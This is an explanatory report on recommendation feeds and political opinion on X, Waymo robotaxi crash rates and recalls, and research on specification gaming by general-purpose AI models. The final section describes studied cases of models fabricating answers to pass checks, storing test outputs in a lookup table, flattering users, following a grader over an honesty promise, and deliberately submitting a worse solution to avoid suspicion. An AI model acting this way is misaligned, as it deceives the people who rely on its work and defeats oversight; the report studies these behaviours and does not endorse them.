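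It is less certain that these new follows caused the change in opinions. The researchers could see which accounts people followed for only 556 of those who had started on the chronological feed. People had also chosen their original feed, and those who preferred the chronological one may react differently to political posts. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but they acknowledge they couldn't adjust for personality.

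The result suggests a new interpretation of academics' studies with Meta during the 2020 US election. In one, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect on X either, so the Meta result doesn't show that Meta's algorithms had never influenced anyone.

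The Meta result doesn't show that the feeds on Facebook and Instagram had a political effect, since it is also what one would expect if they never had any. The platforms also differ, and X is more political. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for people who had not been using it. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether provide a little evidence, although leaving removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Leaving reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, it may have reduced support for Trump, but that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

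### Was the political shift an aim or a by-product?

The experiment on X shows that the algorithm caused a shift, but it is less clear whether X benefited from that shift. People used the platform more with the algorithm on, possibly because the posts were more entertaining rather than because their opinions or follows had changed. The experiment also doesn't show that the algorithm learned during training to select posts for their effect on users' politics.

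Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, provide some evidence that the conservative tilt was a by-product. They reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. The algorithm increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning ones, but this difference disappeared after they controlled for verification status, how agitating and political an account's posts were, and whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had replied to or retweeted the account.

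This analysis is observational, and the part that involved Musk may have been more deliberate than "by-product" suggests. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, Musk's posts appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. Showing an owner's posts to more people can favour one side even if nothing in the ranking code refers to politics.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, gives a similar explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thinks the algorithm promoted the most engaging content, which happened to be conservative at that time and place. If so, the same kind of ranking could push opinion in a different direction in another country.

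X's ranking has changed a great deal since the experiment. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that the code released in 2023 multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By the 2025 release, those boosts had been removed or were in code that no longer ran, although the ranking model still received the author's paid status as an input. The 2025 code could also attach labels from Grok, X's language model, including one for a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used it for ranking.

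In January 2026, X released the code for its feed, which is built around a model based on Grok. X says it has removed all hand-designed features and most hand-written rules. The scoring depends on each user's past interactions, according to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026). This can make the feedback loop faster, because a click can change the user's feed before anyone retrains the model.

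X has continued to change its feed. In July, it began to favour replies from people a user already follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). In October, Musk outlined models that would predict how long people look at a post and whether they read to the end (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*). The opinion changes measured in 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to what the feed does now.

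The only evidence here of systems learning to *seek* a shift comes from simple tests and a simulation, but real platforms may have something like the outer loop. Companies often give two groups of users different versions of a feed and keep the version that produces more engagement. If the trial lasts for weeks, a version can win by changing its users, much as a program could win by guessing above 0.5. This could happen even if nobody at the company intended it and the model trains only on immediate clicks.

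A company could check for this by moving both groups to the same feed after each trial and seeing whether they still behave differently. A lasting difference would show that one version had changed its users, or at least the records the feed relies on. If the winning versions were regularly the ones that left such differences, the company would have reason to suspect that its selection process favoured versions that change people.

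## Driverless taxis: crash rates and recalls

The robots in the RoboColosseum trials failed at most tasks in places they had not trained in. Driverless taxis are also robots, but they carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic every day. The best public data on them come from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the company has had to recall their software several times because the cars kept mishandling particular situations.

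### The comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody was 95% lower, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Luck can't explain a gap that large, even with so few crashes. If the fleet's true rate were 84% below the human figure, it would expect nine such crashes over this distance and have only a 2% chance of three or fewer.

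The count includes every crash a taxi was in, whoever was at fault. The table gives the main types of injury crash over the whole distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
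| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of the taxis' injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so it doesn't show how often another driver ran into the back of a taxi.

The human figures come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They give more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. They also raise the number of injury crashes, since a federal study estimated that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the taxis' rate would still be 74% lower.

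The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), mostly because the human rate is higher in San Francisco, at 6.71 compared with 1.95. The taxis' own rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 across the five areas.

The baseline also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The taxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

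Waymo's researchers developed this method, but others can check it using the underlying data, which Waymo releases. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached the same broad conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

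The institute also says a comparison with another operator isn't possible, because companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Crash counts are hard to judge without mileage, since twenty crashes over 100 million miles would be a far better record than twenty over one million.

The evidence is strong for surface streets in these cities, but it excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo gives no separate rate for fatal crashes because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. Some figures for single cities are also weak. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles driven there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of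 recording none.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Wessling (2025) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* that in September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo taxi breaking this rule. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. According to its opening notice (NHTSA, 2025), the taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm.

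Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software had long included features to keep the taxis from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, it sometimes treated a taxi that was waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and drove the taxi on to clear the road.

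The old features had caused no such trouble until the predictions they relied on changed. This is a kind of distribution shift in which one part of the software changed another part's inputs.

Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, which occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A software recall formally reports a defect and its remedy to the regulator, so no taxi had to go back to a garage. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

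The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it would comply. Waymo declined and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By late January 2026 the district had documented 23 violations, and a spokesperson said they had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026).

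The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, explained one of those later violations in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The taxi then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

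This differs from the defect in the recall report because the taxi waited and sent a sensible query, and a person answered it incorrectly. Five human drivers passed the same stopped bus. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to formally review whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its filing (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

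The fix didn't end the problem, and without the total number of incidents, it's hard to tell how well it worked. If the taxis had wrongly passed 20 buses in the two months before the fix and 40 in the nine school months since, two thirds of the incidents would have come after it, but the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to about 4. The rate per bus encountered might have fallen further, because Waymo's fleet has also grown.

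Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is somewhat encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation, and schools close for part of that period.

NHTSA is separately investigating a collision near a primary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. The child had minor injuries.

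### Floods, closed lanes and police signals

The next recall followed a single incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. That day, Waymo began keeping its taxis away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, says that on faster roads the taxis might slow but not stop for water too deep to cross. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

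Freeways, where Waymo had begun offering rides only in November 2025, caused more persistent trouble. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which taxis in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving there. Neowin's *Waymo recalls self-driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* reports that a further event on 18 May involved seven vehicles and that Waymo took its taxis off freeways the next day.

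In June, Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles because their software could let them enter and drive in freeway construction zones. In a statement quoted by EVwire, Waymo said it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving and told regulators about the problem. According to a copy of the regulator's notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), Waymo began updating the software on 16 June to detect construction zones and avoid entering them.

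The taxis later returned to freeways, and similar incidents followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in which taxis entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a taxi briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo ended freeway trips nationwide.

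On 30 November, Rivers reported two new Waymo recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now the remedy is to keep the taxis off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The other recall concerns taxis that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. Waymo had dealt with one of the two problems before filing and was still working on a remedy for the other.

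The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. At the time, InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into* expected new vans with the sixth generation not to have the problem. The November recalls cover both generations.

### How a low average can hide a repeated mistake

Waymo argues that its taxis must be able to handle many of the difficult situations that people handle, or its crash rate would be higher. This argument is good for common situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but weak for rare ones.

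Suppose a taxi service makes 10 million trips a year, averaging five miles each, and its taxis meet a certain hazard once in 100,000 trips. They mishandle it half the time, and one mistake in fifty injures somebody. Everything else on the road causes 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is Waymo's actual rate. The second column of figures shows the results if the hazard became a hundred times as common.

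| | Hazard once in 100,000 trips | Hazard once in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per year | 100 | 10,000 |
| Mistakes per year | 50 | 5,000 |
| Injury crashes from these mistakes | 1 | 100 |
| All injury crashes per million miles | 0.69 | 2.67 |
| Reduction compared with Waymo's human baseline | 82% | 29% |

When the hazard is rare, the taxis make the same mistake about once a week and their overall record hardly changes. A human driver who made that mistake in one of every hundred encounters with the hazard would be fifty times less likely to make it than a taxi, but would still have a much higher overall crash rate. If the service then moves to a city where the hazard is common, the taxis lose most of their advantage over human drivers, even though they drive exactly as before.

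Such a hazard is also hard to find in advance, because a developer who ran 10,000 test trips would have a 90% chance of never encountering it.

Waymo's crash figures miss most of these failures. A taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate, and the comparison leaves out freeways. The low crash rate is therefore no reason to doubt the recall reports, or vice versa.

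Rare mistakes may also repeat more often in a fleet than among human drivers, because the taxis run much the same software. If one misreads a closed ramp, the next may well do the same. The incidents in Phoenix on 19 April and those on 9 November fit this pattern, since several happened on each day.

The taxis may still handle school buses better than people do. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report doesn't give the figures. A fair comparison would also require the number of stopped buses the taxis met. The regulator, NHTSA, asked for this number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but the recall report doesn't give it either.

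### Why a fix can miss similar cases

A driverless taxi may pass a school bus because it fails to detect the stop arm, because it classifies itself as blocking the bus, or because a human assistant gives it the wrong answer. Waymo's November 2025 update mainly targeted the second cause, though it included other improvements around school buses. It would not have corrected the assistant's answer on 12 January.

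Even for a single cause, engineers can check a fix only against cases they have recorded or thought to simulate. Fei and colleagues' retraining, for example, helped a robot policy far more with moved cameras than with unfamiliar starting poses. Similarly, software that has learned to avoid a freeway ramp with a closure sign may not recognise a lane that police are closing with a moving line of cars, because the two look quite different. It is not publicly known whether this explains the autumn incidents.

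Much else about the causes is unknown to outsiders. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank on the regulator's form in both the school-bus and the flood reports, although it explained the mechanism under another heading in the school-bus report. Of the school-bus incidents after the fix, only the violation on 12 January has a detailed public account of its cause.

The public documents contain no sign of a gamed objective. They describe taxis that failed to recognise a sign, wrongly classified themselves as being in the way, or reacted too weakly to water. If this were specification gaming, the bad behaviour should have raised some score, as circling the lagoon did for the boat. Waymo doesn't publish the objectives it trains its software on, so outsiders can't rule out gaming, but a failure to handle unusual situations is the simpler explanation.

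Restricting where the taxis may drive is a more dependable fix than new software, as long as Waymo can predict where the hazard will occur. A taxi that never uses freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. But the restriction doesn't make the taxi more competent, and the hazard returns when the restriction ends.

### Do the recalls show that oversight works?

The recalls can be taken as a sign that oversight is working. Waymo detected the first school-bus case before anyone issued a citation for it, and had the corrected software in every affected taxi within eight weeks. As InsideEVs points out, Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it doesn't have to wait for car owners to install an update. It restricted driving near floods on the day of the incident. The recall reports are also public, so anyone can follow a defect from one software version to the next, and few other learning systems have a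 comparable record.

NHTSA's school-bus investigation began with a media report. Waymo filed the recall more than three weeks after it finished installing the fix, so the filing made the fix public but did not prompt it. In both the school-bus and construction-zone cases, the taxis kept making similar mistakes after the update.

On this evidence, the recall system is good at detecting failures and distributing updates, but less good at establishing that an update has worked. A recall report records what the company changed, but it doesn't have to include a test of the new software on new cases of stopped buses or closed lanes, or a count of how many the taxis encountered and how many they handled wrongly. The regulator's query on school buses could supply some of this missing evidence, because the regulator will examine what caused the incidents that happened after the fix.

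## General-purpose models: wider ability and continued gaming

Waymo's engineers have had to correct their taxis one hazard at a time. A system with much broader ability might work out for itself that police who are slowing traffic don't want anyone to overtake them. General-purpose AI models, which write software, analyse data and can control robots, let researchers test whether broader ability ends specification gaming. The models' ability has grown very quickly since 2025, but researchers still find them gaming their specifications.

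### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much real work AI agents can do alone. Its 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients, include video games, product designs, architectural drawings and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if its work meets the brief equally well and a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Judging the work as a whole makes the test harder to game, though evaluators have limited time for each project and could miss a well-hidden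 fault.

The researchers keep 230 projects private for scoring. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them, or about six. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, or about 95, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version, Fable 5.1, succeeded on 17.9%.

The index covers a good deal of remote work, but it excludes projects that require talking to people and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent that completes 41.3% of the projects in the index can't necessarily do 41.3% of a freelancer's job.

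Fable 5.2 also scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's simulated robot tasks in Anthropic's own test. No model completed more than 8.8% of the tasks in the earlier comparison by Chen and colleagues. Anthropic may have counted partial progress differently, but general-purpose models are getting much better at controlling robots.

### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series that Chollet began, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all the games. The test also counts the player's actions, because Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns how much experience a system needs to learn something new.

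OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

The setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that they still fit. A person who lost their memory after every move and had to rely on a notepad would probably also do worse than one who could remember.

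Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort. With the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The games were equally unfamiliar in both setups, so this gap suggests that Astra could learn them but was much worse at recording what it would need later, not that it had memorised them.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which score counts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it, while ARC Prize wants every model to use the same interface so that comparisons are fair. Both positions are reasonable. The higher score is more relevant to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own software, but comparing models from different companies requires a common setup.

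OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing these scores directly is a mistake because only the lower one comes from the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the company for basing its claims on the higher score. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

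With the adapted setup, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient for longer. It still doesn't consider Astra generally intelligent, because the games, though unfamiliar, have fixed rules and definite goals. Astra succeeded on only 20.8% of the freelance projects.

### Eight opportunities to game

A high score on either test is little help in predicting what a model does when the score and the purpose of a task conflict. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings with this conflict for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They count an action as gaming if it scores well and the model's developers or users didn't intend it.

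In the data-entry setting, a model has to complete several short tasks, each described in its own text file, and save the answers in a results file. One text file is empty. The model learns that a program will check only whether every task has an answer in roughly the right format. It games the specification if it makes up an answer that passes the check without mentioning that the task was missing. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program and wrote a summary of an article that didn't exist.

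In the customer-service setting, the model answers questions for a software company and has to end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. Another language model plays the customers, one friendly and one belligerent. A model gaming its ratings would leave out the link more often for the belligerent customer. If it omits the link in 30% of those conversations and in 10% of the friendly ones, its gaming rate is 20%. The subtraction keeps accidental omissions from counting as gaming. But the researchers treat negative differences as zero, so a model that treats both customers alike could still have a rate slightly above zero by chance.

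A third setting uses a similar comparison to test whether an email assistant hides a message that recommends replacing it. In another, a model can reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. Two coding settings, one easy and one hard, include a test that expects a wrong result, and the model games them by writing code that passes that test. The last two settings use multiple-choice questions in which the model learns that a wrong answer or a harmful action will score well.

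The models included Grok 4, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. All the leading models gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so the most and the two Claude models the least. Their developers have released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these results don't describe the best models of late 2026.

Some of the settings are also ambiguous. A programmer told to pass all the tests might reasonably write code that passes an incorrect test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it was possible to understand what the task required, because in most settings at least one model rarely gamed.

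The paper's most informative experiment compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that had gamed 20% of the time would rise to between about 26% and 54%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

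This is good evidence that such training increases gaming, but the reason is unclear. Training may have taught the models to game by rewarding similar tricks, made them competent enough to carry out such tricks, or both. The researchers note that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in complicated settings, such as data entry, to have any chance to game. They couldn't separate the two explanations because they had no access to the developers' training records.

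*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Software that passes its tests

The data-entry task is small enough for a person to check by reading the answers. It is hard to check 100,000 lines of code that way, so developers who delegate large programs to AI agents tend to rely on automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading those tests can be.

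Their benchmark has 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The researchers withhold a second set of tests that combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test checks both in one query. The specification requires such combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

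The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. They averaged between 43 and 48 percentage points for Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6. The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. The largest was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. But in the trend the researchers fitted, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

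One agent cheated when building a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked them up when the tests ran. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure that managed the agent kept the table because it had the higher visible score.

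Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a query needed them to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden results "reward hacking", although they say this second kind of failure isn't deliberate.

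The label is too broad. The genuine compiler used no tricks, but it still had a gap of 10 points because it was incomplete and the hidden tests were harder. A large part of the gap is better described as a capability failure that the visible tests missed. This is still a serious problem for a developer who sees only the visible score, but fixing it requires a more skilled agent, whereas fixing the lookup table problem requires a better way of judging the result.

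### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The wrong behavior can win people's approval as easily as it can pass a set of tests. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up is a proxy for a helpful answer, as watch time is for a worthwhile video, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

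The checks before release had also relied on proxies. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and released the update. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because relying on users' approval was part of the problem.

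### Models that side with the grader

A model may flatter users simply because training made agreeable answers more likely, without having learned anything about ratings. A model that had learned to work out what earns a high rating, and then provide it, would be more worrying because it could apply the same strategy to any task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

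A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer when the grader rewards what the developer prefers. To tell the two apart, the researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world where the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

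Each copy had to learn both preferences because, if the documents had described only the grader's, a model might have assumed that the developer shared it and changed its behaviour to please the developer. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

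In the main experiment, a model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. The table shows the share of trials in which each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders prefer honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders prefer finishing the task |
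|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both columns. Loyalty to OpenAI's leaders can't explain its honesty in the second column, because they supposedly wanted the task finished. The early version showed the same tendency, but its difference was 16 points, compared with 78 for the late version.

The researchers found a similar upward trend with harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied between tasks. They also applied the method to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and to a version of it that had already been trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original and 86 in the version that cheated, so training a model in one kind of cheating may make it more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

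These results come from unfinished versions of o3 that the public never used, and the finding may not hold for every model. In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Gaming had increased least in an Olmo 3 model among the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, but it did increase, which suggests that a model can learn to exploit flawed tasks without becoming a reward-seeker.

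### Why varied training may not help

The CoinRun agent stopped running past the coin once its training levels placed the coin in different positions, because the wrong rule, going to the end of the level, then lost points. Reward-seeking is harder to remove in this way. A model that works out what the grader rewards will score well however much the tasks vary, so training never penalises reward-seeking.

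More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for how training makes a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model, in which enough variety allowed reward-seeking to dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

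Suppose a model practises 10,000 times, and each environment has its own trick for scoring well. With a single environment, training can reinforce that trick up to 10,000 times. With 1,000 environments, training can reinforce each trick only about ten times, but every attempt can still reinforce the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards.

However, doing what the user wants is also a general strategy. If every grader rewarded exactly what the user wanted, this strategy would earn as much reward as reward-seeking, and training on varied environments would not favor either. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only in environments where the grader is wrong, so the prediction is most worrying for developers who add many new environments faster than they can check the graders.

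### Does greater ability reduce gaming?

One view is that models game tasks because their understanding is limited, so more capable models should do it less. A good programmer, for example, knows that a client who asks for a compiler doesn't want a table of stored answers. Others expect more capable models to find more loopholes, as Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2020.

On SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. OpenAI reports an even larger improvement on a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task attacks something outside its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of trials when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test after AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

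In contrast, gaming increased after reinforcement learning. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at low and high reasoning effort also gamed slightly more at high effort, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. But the two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which METR, a research organisation, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

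Separating gaming into two steps, finding a loophole and using it, resolves some of the disagreement. Suppose a weak model finds a loophole in 20% of tasks and uses half of those it finds, so it games 10% of tasks. A stronger model finds one in 80% of tasks. It games 40% of tasks if it also uses half of those it finds, but only 8% if it uses one in ten. Greater ability raises the rate at which a model finds loopholes, but whether it lowers the rate at which the model uses them depends on what training has rewarded.

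A more capable model can also do more tasks honestly, so it needs loopholes less often. This probably explains much of the improvement on SpecBench, where most of the gap came from programs that didn't work properly rather than from tricks. But it can't explain behaviour in the data-entry and coding settings, where no honest answer earns full marks. So tests with impossible tasks may overstate how often capable models game in ordinary use, while showing more clearly what they do when honesty lowers their score.

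A model can also understand an intention without acting on it. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but other text in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly set the user's request aside and gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case reported by Anthropic, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Neither model had misunderstood the task, and the second seems to have understood very well what people would object to.

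The first view is right about failures that come from misunderstanding, and greater ability should keep reducing those. But that is no reason to expect the same of models that understand the request and still pursue a high score. Astra's result shows that a more capable model can game less on a particular test, but it doesn't settle whether greater ability was the cause, because OpenAI also changed its alignment training. The model may also have recognised the test, and OpenAI found its written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

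### What mitigations achieve

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried giving models an honest alternative to gaming, such as permission to skip a task they couldn't do. In the data-entry setting, this cut the gaming rate to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. Across the data-entry and coding settings, it greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models but had little effect on the others, and some gamed slightly more.

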